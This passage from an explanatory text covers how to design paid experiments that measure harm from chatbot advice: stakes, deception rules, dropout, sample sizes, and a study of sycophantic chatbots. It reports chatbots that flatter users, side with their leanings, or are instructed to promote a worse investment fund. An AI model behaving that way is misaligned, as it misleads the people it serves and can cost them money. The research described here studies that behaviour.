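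Harrison had criticised experiments by Cox, Smith and Walker, who replied in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions* (1992). They objected that he had reported median losses, although a median bid rarely wins. In the invented auction, someone who values the item at $9 and overbids by the same proportion loses 29 cents. In one series of their experiments, participants earned an average of $22.48 per experiment, whereas risk-neutral bidding would have earned them $48.42. Cox and colleagues had also tested the criticism directly and found that tripling the winners' profits had no significant effect on bids. In later experiments by Smith and Walker, multiplying payoffs by up to 20 moved bids slightly further from the risk-neutral prediction. Carelessness therefore apparently did not cause the high bids, although flat payoffs had made it a possible explanation.

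Following a chatbot may be the easiest way to be careless, which is a problem for advice research. Carelessness alone would not make the chatbot look harmful, since people who decide without a chat can be careless too.

### How stakes could change reliance on advice

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe this problem with a simple model. Someone can accept an AI's answer at no effort or work out their own. If they know how accurate each would be and care only about the average payment and the effort, they accept the AI's answer when

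AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − (cost of effort / stakes)

Suppose Dana would be right 80% of the time on her own, the AI is right 60% of the time, and she would pay 3 cents to avoid the effort of working out an answer. If a right answer pays 10 cents, accepting the AI's answer is worth 6 cents on average and working it out is worth 8 − 3 = 5 cents. She does better by accepting the AI's answer, even though she knows the AI is less accurate than she is. If a right answer pays $1, accepting is worth 60 cents and working it out is worth 77. The two choices are worth the same when a right answer pays 15 cents.

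Higher stakes therefore make Dana check more, but only because she knows that the AI is worse than she is. If a persuasive chatbot convinces her that it is right 90% of the time, she will follow it at any stakes. Higher stakes could even increase reliance. In the model, advice takes no effort, but a real user has to ask questions and read the replies, so someone who would guess for 10 cents might consult the chatbot at length for $10.

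### What larger payments change

In *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 studies that compared different levels of performance pay, including no pay. The most common result was no change in average performance. When pay did matter, the effect came more often from introducing a payment than from raising an existing one. Camerer and Hogarth did not select the studies at random, and they counted results instead of pooling the data, so they could have missed small effects.

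Payment improved performance most on tasks where trying harder helps. In one study, people paid for each item they remembered recalled 12.0 of 28 items, compared with 9.8 for people paid a flat fee. When they only had to recognise the items, the difference was small (16.3 against 15.8).

In another study, payment made people more likely to reject good advice. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked participants to predict from students' grades who had won honours. They gave participants a formula that was right 70% of the time and warned that it was hard to beat. Unpaid participants generally used the formula and got 66% right. Participants who earned 10 cents per prediction tended to abandon it and got 63% right. Higher stakes in a study of AI advice could likewise make people rely less on a chatbot, reducing both the harm from bad advice and the benefit of good advice.

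Higher pay also often reduces the spread of answers. Camerer and Hogarth cite a study in which higher pay halved the standard deviation of people's bids in the BDM procedure without changing the average. With half the standard deviation, a study needs only a quarter as many participants to detect a given difference, and the savings can offset part of the cost of larger stakes.

Few of these studies used sums that would matter much to participants. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) is an exception. It gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong. Each student answered two unpaid questions on one type of problem, then two questions on another type for a possible bonus of either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was more than the median participant's monthly income. The table shows the results for the paid questions, as implied by the published estimates.

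| Problem | Correct, $1.30 bonus | Correct, $130 bonus | Largest improvement within the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | 48% | 18 points |
| Probability problems stated in percentages | 11% | 8% | 4 points |
| Probability problems stated in numbers of people | 25% | 33% | 18 points |
| Logic puzzle about abstract cards | 19% | 14% | 3 points |
| The same puzzle about under-age drinking | 59% | 62% | 14 points |

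Only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant. In another task, people's estimates shifted towards an irrelevant number about equally at both levels of pay. Participants did try harder for the larger bonus, taking 39% longer on average. The 68 researchers and students who forecast the results had expected performance to improve by about 25% when the bonus rose from $1.30 to $130.

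Participants performed about as well unpaid as they did for $1.30, but that comparison is weaker because the unpaid questions always came first. Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps people resist a hasty answer but does not help when they don't know the method they need.

None of the Nairobi participants had an adviser, so applying the result to chatbots takes some guesswork. Higher stakes probably help most when users already know how to check the advice. In the fund experiment, an investor who thought to compare (*x* − 2) × 0.91 with (*x* − 6) × 0.97 could have caught the chatbot's error with a calculator. Without that idea, an investor might have thought for 40% longer and still followed the chatbot, or spent the extra time asking it more questions.

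### Stakes and willingness to take risks

Larger payments have a clearer effect on risk taking. *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) used a list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, then multiplied all the prizes by 20, 50 or 90. At 90 times, the riskier lottery paid $346.50 or $9. A risk-neutral person picks the safer lottery in four of the ten choices. The table shows how often participants picked it.

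| Prizes | Safe choices, paid | Safe choices, hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2 | – |
| 20 times | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 50 times | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 90 times | 7.2 | 5.3 |

Participants became much more cautious when the larger prizes were real and hardly changed when they were imaginary. Only 19 people faced the 50-fold prizes and 18 the 90-fold ones. A more serious problem was that most people made the low-paid choices first, which could have affected their later answers. Holt and Laury addressed this in a 2005 follow-up by giving each person only one level of payment. Multiplying real prizes by 20 still raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7, compared with a rise from 5.6 to 5.7 for hypothetical prizes.

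If a chatbot recommends a gamble, an experiment with small stakes may therefore overstate how many people would take it with serious money. It may not overstate the chatbot's influence, though, because people who decide alone also become more cautious at higher stakes. In Dana's experiment, 60 in 100 people invested without the chat and 80 with it. At $1,000, the numbers might be 30 and 50, which leaves the effect at 20 percentage points, or 30 and 35, which reduces it to 5. Holt and Laury's results are compatible with either. A dominated option avoids part of this problem because it is the worse choice whatever a person's attitude to risk.

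### Paying people to decide for themselves

Researchers can also alter reliance by changing what they pay for. Holstein and colleagues tested this in an experiment first released in 2025. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence, and either accepted the suggestion or chose to classify the image themselves.

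One group earned 6p for every right answer. A second earned 3p, plus 3p if they had chosen to classify the image themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p if they had classified the image themselves when the AI's confidence was low. Every group could earn at most £1.80.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's suggestion | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
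| Accepted it on images where people usually beat the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Answers correct | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses clearly reduced reliance on the AI, including on images where people would usually have done better alone. But some of the drop came from participants who chose to classify the image themselves and then gave the AI's answer anyway. The measured rate of this behaviour was 45% with the bonus on every image, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some participants wrote that they had done it for the money, though some of the matches could be honest agreement. Both bonuses also reduced acceptance on images where the AI was usually better.

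The evidence that the targeted bonus improved decisions is weaker than the published tests suggest. Holstein and colleagues report a significant rise in accuracy, with a *t* statistic of 5.04. But the rise was 0.09 standard deviations, and with 60 people per group that would ordinarily give a *t* of about 0.5, far from significant. Their method of weighting participants may explain the discrepancy. The overall fall in reliance is still highly significant by the same check. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly, so they gave only about 15.4 right answers each, compared with 16.3 without a bonus.

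This experiment shows that a payment rule can change the behaviour a researcher wants to measure. It does not show the effect of larger stakes, because the maximum payment was held constant. Researchers studying decision harm should pay participants for the quality of their final decisions, whether or not they followed the advice. Otherwise participants may avoid the chatbot, or pretend to, in order to earn more.

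Even a neutral payment rule can make people less generous and more cautious. This helps if the researcher wants to predict real choices about money, but it can be a drawback if the everyday decision being studied involves no payment.

### Raising the stakes on a fixed budget

Suppose a researcher has 400 participants and $800 for bonuses. After a chat, each participant chooses between two savings accounts. After fees, one account leaves them with 1,000 points and the other with 900. The researcher could convert points into money in several ways.

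| Payment rule | Better account | Worse account | Cost of a mistake if paid | Average cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone 0.2 cents per point | $2 | $1.80 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Pay 20 people, drawn at random, 4 cents per point | $40 | $36 | $4 | $0.20 |
| Pay everyone 2 cents for each point above 900 | $2 | $0 | $2 | $2 |
| Pay 20 people, drawn at random, 40 cents for each point above 900 | $40 | $0 | $40 | $2 |

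Each rule costs at most $800. Drawing 20 winners makes the prize 20 times as large but leaves the average cost of a mistake unchanged. Paying only for points above 900 is usually the best place to start, because it raises that average tenfold at no extra cost and keeps the accounts the same. Increasing the worse account's fees would also raise the stakes, but it would make the right answer easier to see.

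When the answer is a number, the researcher can make payments steeper around the correct value. Enke and colleagues paid for some answers only if they were within two points of the correct one. But an answer just outside that range then earns no more than one far from it. This kind of rule is also unsuitable for eliciting beliefs about uncertain events, because it is not a proper scoring rule.

A small chance of a large prize helps only if people respond more to the size of the prize than to the odds. Some evidence suggests they do. In *Pay Few Subjects but Pay Them Well*, March, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2016) gave Holt and Laury's list to two laboratory groups of 60. In one group they paid four people an expected €120 each, and in the other they paid 20 people an expected €24 each, so the expected cost was €480 either way. Among full-time students, the larger prizes produced about 0.9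 more safe choices, as one would expect if the prize mattered more than the odds, but the difference was not significant across all participants.

March and colleagues also ran the task online, where they paid only five of 3,582 people. About 14% of these participants gave inconsistent answers, compared with about 5% in the laboratory, although either the long odds or the online setting could explain the difference. March and colleagues also cite an experiment by Baltussen and colleagues (2012) in which a 10% chance of payment made people less risk averse in a more complicated task. Researchers who use a draw should therefore report the odds and the average stakes as well as the prize. For example, we can't tell how much each choice was worth in the £97 charity lottery described earlier without knowing its odds, even though the prize makes the stakes sound high.

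Another option is to recruit in a country where the same sum is worth more. Enke and colleagues equate their $130 bonus with about $2,350 for an American, in line with an 18-fold difference in income per head. But people elsewhere may differ in how much they use chatbots, how far they trust them and which language they prefer, so the results may not carry over to the users the researcher wants to study.

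Finally, the researcher could recruit 40 people instead of 400 and pay each of them ten times as much. This does raise everyone's stakes, but it makes the standard error about three times as large.

The choice of rule also affects how large the harm looks in dollars. If a chatbot moves 25 in 100 people to the worse account, the decision harm is 5 cents per person under the first two rules and 50 cents under the others. It therefore makes sense to report the shift in choices and the stakes alongside the dollar figure.

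### From a few pounds to savings and health

*High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs* cites Holt and Laury's results as evidence that hypothetical and low-paid choices predict higher-paid ones poorly. These results are a reason to be cautious about assuming that people would treat their savings as they treat money in a laboratory. The same caution applies to generosity, since someone who gives away part of a £1 bonus may react differently when asked to give £1,000.

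Participants also need roughly the same opportunities to check the advice as real users have. Camerer and Hogarth point out that experiments measure short-run effects, whereas people who face new incentives outside the laboratory can practise, take classes or seek advice. Someone moving a pension can take time to think and ask a relative, which might protect them from a mistake they would make in a ten-minute study. But they might also spend weeks discussing the plan with the same chatbot.

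The chatbot also has to behave the same way regardless of how much money is at stake, but it might add warnings or recommend a professional when a user mentions their life savings. Researchers can check this cheaply by repeating the same conversations and changing only the amount of money mentioned.

Results from experiments with money at stake are harder to extrapolate to health decisions, which also depend on fear, pain and a doctor's opinion. A paid quiz on symptoms can show whether a chatbot makes people worse at answering medical questions, but not whether they would skip a treatment on its advice.

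For financial decisions, the best evidence comes from varying the stakes within the study. Holstein and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of AI-assisted decisions that had varied the reward for correct decisions. Wang and colleagues published it in 2022, and it was designed to predict behaviour. To measure how stakes change the harm, a researcher can randomly assign people to low or high stakes and, separately, to the advice or the comparison condition. Each person should face only one level of stakes, as in Holt and Laury's second experiment. Here is an invented result.

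| | Stakes of $0.20 | Stakes of $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the better account without the chat | 70% | 80% |
| Chose the better account after bad advice | 40% | 70% |
| Shift caused by the advice | 30 points | 10 points |
| Decision harm per person | $0.06 | $2.00 |

In this example, people are much harder to mislead when the stakes are higher, but the harm is still 33 times as large because each mistake costs 100 times as much. A study run only at 20 cents would have overstated the chatbot's influence at $20 and badly understated the dollar loss.

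Such a study needs many participants. With 800 people in four equal groups and about half of them choosing correctly, it has an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of advice, averaged over both levels of stakes. To have the same chance of detecting a difference between the effects at low and high stakes, that difference must be at least 20 points. Stakes that are far apart, such as the $1.30 and $130 in Nairobi, make a difference easier to detect than $1 and $2 would.

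## Running the study honestly and estimating the harm

A $20 stake motivates participants only if they expect to be paid. If Dana thinks there is a 50% chance that the researcher has invented the payments, she expects a $20 mistake to cost her only $10 on average. Doubts about payment therefore weaken the incentive that the payment rule was designed to create.

### Telling the truth about payment

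Experimental economists forbid deception. Vernon Smith proposed the ban early in the field's history and later said his real reason was that deceiving people is immoral. Gneezy also reviews practical arguments for the ban. Participants who suspect a trick may act on that suspicion instead of responding to the incentives, and one researcher's lies may make participants distrust the next researcher.

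Some doubts can bias the result as well as weaken the incentive. Suppose Dana trusts that she can keep her $10 but suspects that the researcher has rigged the venture to fail. She keeps the money whatever the chatbot says, and the study wrongly finds that the chatbot has no influence.

The evidence that deception damages later studies is mixed. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, deceived some participants, told them so, and observed them in a later study. According to Gneezy, significantly fewer of the deceived participants came back, and many of those who did changed their behaviour. But Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch (2019), as described in the Psychonomic Society's *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, found that suspicious participants behaved no differently from trusting ones in four common economic tasks.

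Psychologists are more tolerant of deception because it can give them tighter control over what participants experience. The American Psychological Association permits it only if no effective honest alternative is feasible. Researchers must explain the deception to participants by the end of data collection and let them withdraw their data. Google DeepMind's manipulation study, for instance, used simulated investments and donations.

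Online participants take part in studies from both fields and may not know which rules on deception apply. Maier and colleagues truthfully told everyone that their study involved no deception, yet only 64% of those with a human adviser believed the adviser was human. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), a paid experiment with groups of four, 18.6% of participants said they had doubted whether their group was as described. Gneezy suggests keeping the strict ban on deception in physical laboratories and adopting a looser rule online that prohibits outright lies but tolerates some misleading omissions.

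Economists already accept many omissions. The investors in the fund experiment, for example, did not know that the chatbot had instructions to promote one fund. Hersch objects in *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban on Deception* that misleading people without lying can also make them distrust later researchers, so the usual argument for banning deception applies to both. A researcher can avoid much of this problem by telling every group that they may get one of several chatbots, some of which give worse advice than others. The warning may make people more careful, in which case the study will measure the harm to warned users.

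### Protecting participants from the bad advice

A study of harmful advice should guarantee a minimum payment and take any losses from a bonus, never from participants' own money. Greubel and colleagues paid a fixed £2.50. People who failed the comprehension questions could still receive it if they finished. Participants earned £4.46 on average and took a median of 14 minutes.

Participants also need to leave without believing anything false that the chatbot told them, so the debrief has to do more than say the chatbot was biased. In the fund experiment, a good debrief would name the better fund for the amount the person invested and show the calculation. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which studied a chatbot with a hidden incentive, participants first received a partial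 debrief and judged whether the incentive was morally wrong, then received a full explanation. Using invented products adds some protection, because participants can't buy the wrong fund afterwards.

Researchers can also repay participants what the advice cost them, but participants who expect to get their losses back have no financial reason to choose well. Suppose 375 people receive bad advice and 46% of them choose the worse option, which costs them $2. Without the advice, 36% would have chosen it, so the average harm is 20 cents per person.

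| Repayment after the study | Total cost | Stakes if participants expect it |
|---|---|---|
| $2 to each person who chose the worse option | $345 | $0 |
| 20 cents to everyone | $75 | $2 |
| $2 to everyone | $750 | $2 |

A flat payment preserves the incentive because it doesn't depend on the choice. Twenty cents covers the average harm, but some people lose more than that. With $2, everyone ends up with at least as much as the better option alone would have paid. If the researcher announces the payment in advance, the comparison group should get it too, which doubles the cost.

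Repaying only the people who chose badly works only if participants don't expect it, so it may stop working if they hear about it from others. A researcher who says "your choice determines your bonus" while planning to refund every mistake is also deceiving participants, even though they gain from it. Gneezy gives the similar example of an experimenter who promises a coin toss, skips it and tells everyone that they have won.

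An ethics board should review the study before recruitment starts, including the largest possible loss, the chatbot's instructions and the text of the debrief. Akbulut and colleagues used an internal Google DeepMind board chaired by independent academics. Maier and colleagues went to a committee at the University of Bath, and Greubel and colleagues went to the German Association for Experimental Economic Research.

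### Participants who use their own chatbot

Paying for correct answers gives people a reason to look them up. Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues (2019), in *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs*, asked more than 3,600 people in Germany to estimate average earnings and public spending per school pupil. They offered a random half of respondents in the usual design extra tokens, worth about €0.33, for a roughly correct answer.

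The rest answered the same questions without being offered payment. The offer made the spending estimates more accurate but hardly changed the earnings estimates. The spending figure was easy to find online, unlike the earnings figures, and the answers from people offered payment clustered at values that appeared at the top of search results. In a further experiment, simply encouraging people to use a search engine had almost the same effect as the payment.

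Chatbots make looking things up even easier. The best evidence on how often this happens is *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their records on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of 712,930 submissions. Although 68% of these workers had used it at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Assistance was more common in studies that paid more. Researchers almost always paid for assisted submissions. Even when the instructions had clearly prohibited AI, they paid for all 60 assisted submissions on which they had made a payment decision.

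The true figure could be higher, because 76.5% of these workers also used other AI services, which the researchers couldn't observe. Chatbot use also appears to vary by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in mid-2025 and checked their written answers for signs of chatbot use, such as pasted text. They suspected under 10% of participants on Prolific of using chatbots, and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

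Outside help can bias a harm estimate in either direction. Suppose 64% of people choose correctly without advice and 54% after bad advice, and that anyone who consults their own chatbot has a 95% chance of choosing correctly.

| Who consults their own chatbot | Correct without advice | Correct after bad advice | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 64% | 54% | 10 points |
| 10% of both groups | 67.1% | 58.1% | 9 points |
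| 10% of the no-advice group only | 67.1% | 54% | 13.1 points |

The last row is plausible because the other group already has a chatbot to talk to.

Asking people not to use AI is an easy precaution. Xu and Malkin detected no chatbot use among the 50 Prolific participants they asked to avoid it, though that group is too small to show that requests always work. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected chatbot use but made the data worse. With participants' consent, researchers can also record pasted text and switches between browser tabs, and report the rates for each group. Akbulut and colleagues barred participants from leaving the browser window, but that doesn't stop anyone from using a phone. Participants can't look up invented products with a search engine, but a chatbot can still compare two invented funds if someone types in the fees.

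### Dropout, comprehension and belief in the adviser

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable if more people drop out of one than the other. Suppose 5% of the no-advice group and 15% of the bad-advice group drop out, and 64% and 54% of those who remain choose correctly. If everyone who left the first group would have chosen wrongly and everyone who left the second correctly, the shares choosing correctly in the full groups would be 60.8% and 60.9%, and the advice would have done no harm. Under the opposite assumption, they would be 65.8% and 45.9%, a harm of about 20 points. These cases are extreme, but they show that even a modest difference in dropout can make the size of the harm very uncertain.

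Live conversations between participants make dropout worse. Greubel and colleagues excluded or lost 498 of their 4,198 recruits, partly because some people in the treatments that required a partner gave up waiting for one. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence*, one person's departure ended the session for the whole group, and 246 of the 310 people who began completed the game.

The best protection against uneven dropout is to assign people to groups as late as possible, after the instructions and the comprehension questions. Conlon and Schwardmann screened out 13.6% of people before the first task. Each remaining participant then made some decisions with the ordinary chatbot, some with the more sycophantic one and some with neither, so anyone who quit dropped out of all three conditions. Giving the comparison group an equally long activity also helps.

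Comprehension questions test whether people understand how their choices affect their pay. If people answer these questions after seeing the advice, excluding those who fail can bias the comparison, because the advice may have caused their confusion. If they answer beforehand, the estimate still applies only to those who passed, and people who struggle with the instructions may be the easiest to mislead.

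The main analysis should keep all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to, including those who doubt what they were told about their adviser. Maier and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the people who believed that their human adviser was human, and donations still did not differ between the groups. This check is useful, but those people were no longer a random sample, because something about the adviser's messages may have convinced them.

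### Average loss, share harmed and large losses

A study needs far fewer participants if it calculates the average loss per person from expected payoffs, as in the harm formula, rather than from the money people actually win or lose. In Dana's original experiment, the average harm was 50 cents. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 80 people per group with expected payoffs and about 5,850 with actual payoffs. If each person makes several decisions, the standard errors have to account for the tendency of one person's answers to resemble each other.

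The share of people harmed is harder to estimate, because the shift in choices is a net figure. If correct choices fall from 64% to 54%, the advice must have turned at least 10% of people from a right choice to a wrong one. The share is exactly 10% only if the advice helped nobody, which may be nearly true of a chatbot that always promotes the worse option, but not of one that merely agrees with its users. It could be as high as 46%, everyone who chose wrongly with the advice, if the advice also helped the 36% who would have chosen wrongly without it.

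An average can also hide rare but serious losses:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| People moved to a worse choice | 10 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Loss for each of them | $2 | $20 |
| Average harm | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| People per 1,000 who lose more than $10 because of the advice | 0 | 10 |

Researchers should report how many people in each group lost more than an amount chosen in advance. Small studies provide little evidence about rare losses. If 1 person in 1,000 suffers a large loss, there is a 69% chance that a group of 375 will include no such person. Even when none of the 375 has a large loss, the true rate could be as high as about 0.8% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

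### How many people to recruit

The number needed per group to compare two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 correspond, as before, to the 5% significance level and 80% power. About 64% of investors in the fund experiment chose correctly without advice. To detect a fall to 54%, a researcher needs

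*n* = 7.84 × (0.2304 + 0.2484) / 0.01 ≈ 375

| Correct choices fall from 64% to | People per group |
|---|---|
| 35% | 43 |
| 49% | 168 |
| 54% | 375 |
| 59% | 1,480 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires roughly four times the sample. The effect in the first row is close to the one Greubel and colleagues found for a chatbot instructed to promote the worse fund. Ordinary sycophancy may have a much smaller effect, so a study of it should not base its sample size on that figure.

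Each group needs 375 people who finish the study. If 12% drop out or fail the checks, as in the fund experiment, the researcher should recruit about 426 per group. If 10% of each group consult their own chatbot, as in the earlier example, the effect shrinks to 9 points and about 450 people per group need to finish. At Greubel and colleagues' average payment of £4.46, two groups of 375 would cost about £3,350 before the platform's fees.

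### Registering the plan and reporting a null result

Preregistration means recording a dated plan before collecting the data, so that the results can't influence it. For a study of decision harm, the plan should state the main comparison, the definition of a worse decision, whose payoffs count, the sample size, the exclusions and how dropouts will be handled. Greubel and colleagues registered their exclusion rule and the number of investors in each treatment, and stated in advance that the comparison with professional advisers was exploratory.

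Studies can run into problems that their registered plans don't cover. Maier and colleagues' software accepted donations of up to £100 although the prize was £97, and eight people entered £100. The researchers disclosed the error, capped those answers at £97 and reported that the original values gave the same results. They also stated that their Bayesian analysis was not in the registered plan.

If the study finds the expected 10-point fall with 375 people per group, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to 17 points. With $2 at stake, that is an average harm of 20 cents per person, with an interval from 6 to 34 cents. The researcher can report this estimate alongside the comparison condition and the cost of a mistake.

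Now suppose correct choices fall only from 64% to 61%. The difference is not significant, but the interval for the average effect runs from a gain of 8 cents to a loss of 20 cents, so the harm the study was designed to detect has not been ruled out. Readers would miss this if the paper reported only "no significant difference" instead of the interval in money.

To support a claim that any harm is negligible, the researcher has to decide beforehand how much harm would matter and then show that the whole interval lies below that limit. If the limit is 10 cents, 375 people per group are too few. Even if both groups chose identically, the interval would reach about 14 cents. If the advice has no effect, the researcher needs about 1,450 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-cent harm.

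## Testing whether sycophantic advice distorts paid decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (revised October 2026) ran the fullest paid test of sycophantic advice so far. They tested whether a chatbot that sides with its users pushes them further in the direction they already lean. They used thirty kinds of decision, so the result does not rest on a single task.

### Ten decisions per person

In March 2026, 1,510 US adults took part through Prolific, for a median of 60 minutes. Each faced ten tasks drawn at random from the thirty. Conlon and Schwardmann adapted the tasks from an earlier project on economic choice, which kept them from picking ones that suited a particular answer. Every task followed the same steps:

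1. The participant read about the decision and had to answer two comprehension questions correctly.
2. They said which way they were leaning. If they could share $3 with a stranger, for example, the options were "Send little or nothing" and "Send a substantial amount". This answer was unpaid.
3. The computer assigned them to no chat, an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes. They opened with a ready-made message, which participants could edit, that described the task and stated their leaning.
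4. They made their final decision, then answered questions about their confidence, other people's choices and any chatbot they had used.

Each participant did three or four tasks in each of the three conditions. The two chatbots ran on the same models (GPT-4o or GPT-5.2) and had the same instructions, except for one extra sentence telling the more sycophantic chatbot to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide".

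### What the decisions paid

Twenty-four of the thirty tasks were paid, using the random-payment rule described earlier. The instructions said that the researchers would draw one of each person's ten tasks at random and carry out that decision.

| Task | What the participant received if it was drawn |
|---|---|
| Estimate a tax bill from a table of rates | $3 if the estimate was within $500 |
| Share $3 with a stranger | Whatever they kept |
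| Cooperate with an anonymous partner or defect | $1 to $8, depending on both choices |
| Count the 1s in up to 20 tables of numbers | $0.25 for each table they had agreed to do |
| Split an imaginary $1,000 between savings and a stock fund | 1/350 of the portfolio's value a year later, or about $3 |

In the six hypothetical tasks, participants gave a price for coffee, the extra monthly cost worth paying for a hybrid car, a stock market forecast, the present value of $100 in six months, a health budget and their level of support for an economic policy.

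A $3 prize with a one in ten chance of counting is worth 30 cents on average, and some mistakes cost far less. The stock fund historically returned about 5% a year, compared with 2% for savings. Moving $100 of the portfolio between them would therefore change the expected bonus by $3/350, less than a cent, even if the task is drawn for payment.

### Measuring sycophancy in the transcripts

The researchers listed 201 arguments that could come up, each favouring one side of a task. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then read all 10,019 conversations and recorded which arguments the chatbot had raised. It also rated how much the chatbot agreed with and flattered the user. Four research assistants checked a sample of 160 conversations. They agreed with the model on about 79% of the arguments and with each other on about 73%.

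On average, 62% of the arguments the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, and the extra sentence increased this to 77%. The ordinary chatbot was fairly typical of the market. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, all of them favoured the user's side, though about three quarters did so less than the ordinary chatbot.

An agreeable reply could still contain a warning. One participant was leaning towards committing to many counting jobs. The ordinary chatbot said that this could boost their earnings, but also calculated that 20 jobs would pay $5 for 20 to 40 minutes of tedious work. The participant chose ten.

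### Convergence and divergence

If sycophancy traps people in their own views, those with opposite leanings should end up further apart after a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann call this divergence, and they call the opposite convergence. They label one direction in each task "up" (sending more money, for example) and the other "down", and calculate

change in the gap = (average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down, with a chat) − (the same difference without a chat)

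The unit is the standard deviation of choices without a chat, so that tasks in dollars, percentages and hours can be pooled.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People leaning up | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| People leaning down | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Change in the gap | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| 95% interval for the change in the gap | −0.28 to −0.15 | −0.10 to +0.04 |

The gap was 1.03 standard deviations without a chat, so the ordinary chatbot reduced it by about a fifth. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap almost unchanged, and the interval is consistent with at most a small increase on average.

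Whether sycophancy looks harmless depends on the comparison. Neither chatbot drove people apart compared with no chat, but the more sycophantic one left them 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary one did, a highly significant difference. The experiment had no balanced chatbot. If the gap between people grows linearly with sycophancy, a chatbot that gave equal numbers of arguments for each side would have narrowed it by roughly 0.36 standard deviations, so even ordinary sycophancy may have prevented some convergence.

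The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. It widened with at least marginal significance only for the price of coffee, a hypothetical task, and one or two such results would be expected by chance in thirty tests. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant differences between types of task, such as moral and non-moral ones, but they did not compare paid tasks with hypothetical ones.

The size of the convergence is less certain than its direction. Three tasks offered only two options. If most people already choose the option they lean towards, random changes of mind bring the groups closer together. When the researchers replaced these three choices with participants' stated confidence, the estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.13 but remained significant (both figures adjust for differences between people and tasks).

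### Unpaid confidence told a different story

The experiment also measured the gap in two other kinds of answer.

| Answer | Paid? | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final choice | In 24 of 30 tasks | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Guess about what others chose | $0.25 if one randomly drawn guess was accurate | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Confidence that the best choice lay on the side they had leaned towards | No | −0.07 | +0.12 |

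From the confidence ratings alone, one would have concluded that the more sycophantic chatbot polarized people. Perhaps participants expressed confidence more freely because their ratings didn't affect their pay. Their beliefs may instead have strengthened without changing this decision, and stronger beliefs could affect later decisions. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the confidence question and the choice differed in content as well as payment.

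### What experts had expected

Conlon and Schwardmann described the design and all thirty tasks to 249 researchers from fields including economics, psychology and computer science. About 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic. When asked to assume that it was, 82% predicted divergence, and only 10% predicted at least as much convergence as the study found.

These forecasts were unpaid, but a smaller group of 110 experts went on to forecast results for individual tasks, with a chance to win a $100 gift card for accuracy. On average they expected the gap to widen by 0.08 standard deviations, whereas it had narrowed by 0.14 on the comparable measure. The questions about sycophancy came before those about choices, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that this order may have led the experts to expect more divergence.

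### Choosing the same chatbot again

After each chat, participants chose whether to use the same chatbot or a different one in a later conversation. For a random 1% of participants, one of these choices took effect. People chose the same chatbot 65% of the time. They chose it 1.5 percentage points less often after using the more sycophantic version, but this difference was only marginally significant. They also rated that version slightly less useful and less enjoyable.

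The incentive was very weak, since a choice had at most a 1% chance of affecting one short conversation. Still, people's choices did reflect other preferences, as they chose GPT-5.2 again 5.6 points more often than GPT-4o. The result is some evidence against a demand for extra sycophancy. It does not show that people dislike sycophancy, because the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. Unlike the bids described earlier, it also does not measure how much people would pay for the advice.

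### Do users discount flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect chatbots to take their side, and that users correct for this. In their model, the chatbot has its own estimate of the best answer and shifts it towards the user's leaning. The user subtracts the shift they expect and averages the result with their own view.

Suppose two users start with estimates of 60 and 40, the chatbot's own estimate is 50, and users give the advice the same weight as their own opinion.

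| Actual shift | Shift users expect | What the chatbot tells them | What they infer | Final answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 55 and 45 | 50 and 50 | 55 and 45 | 10 |
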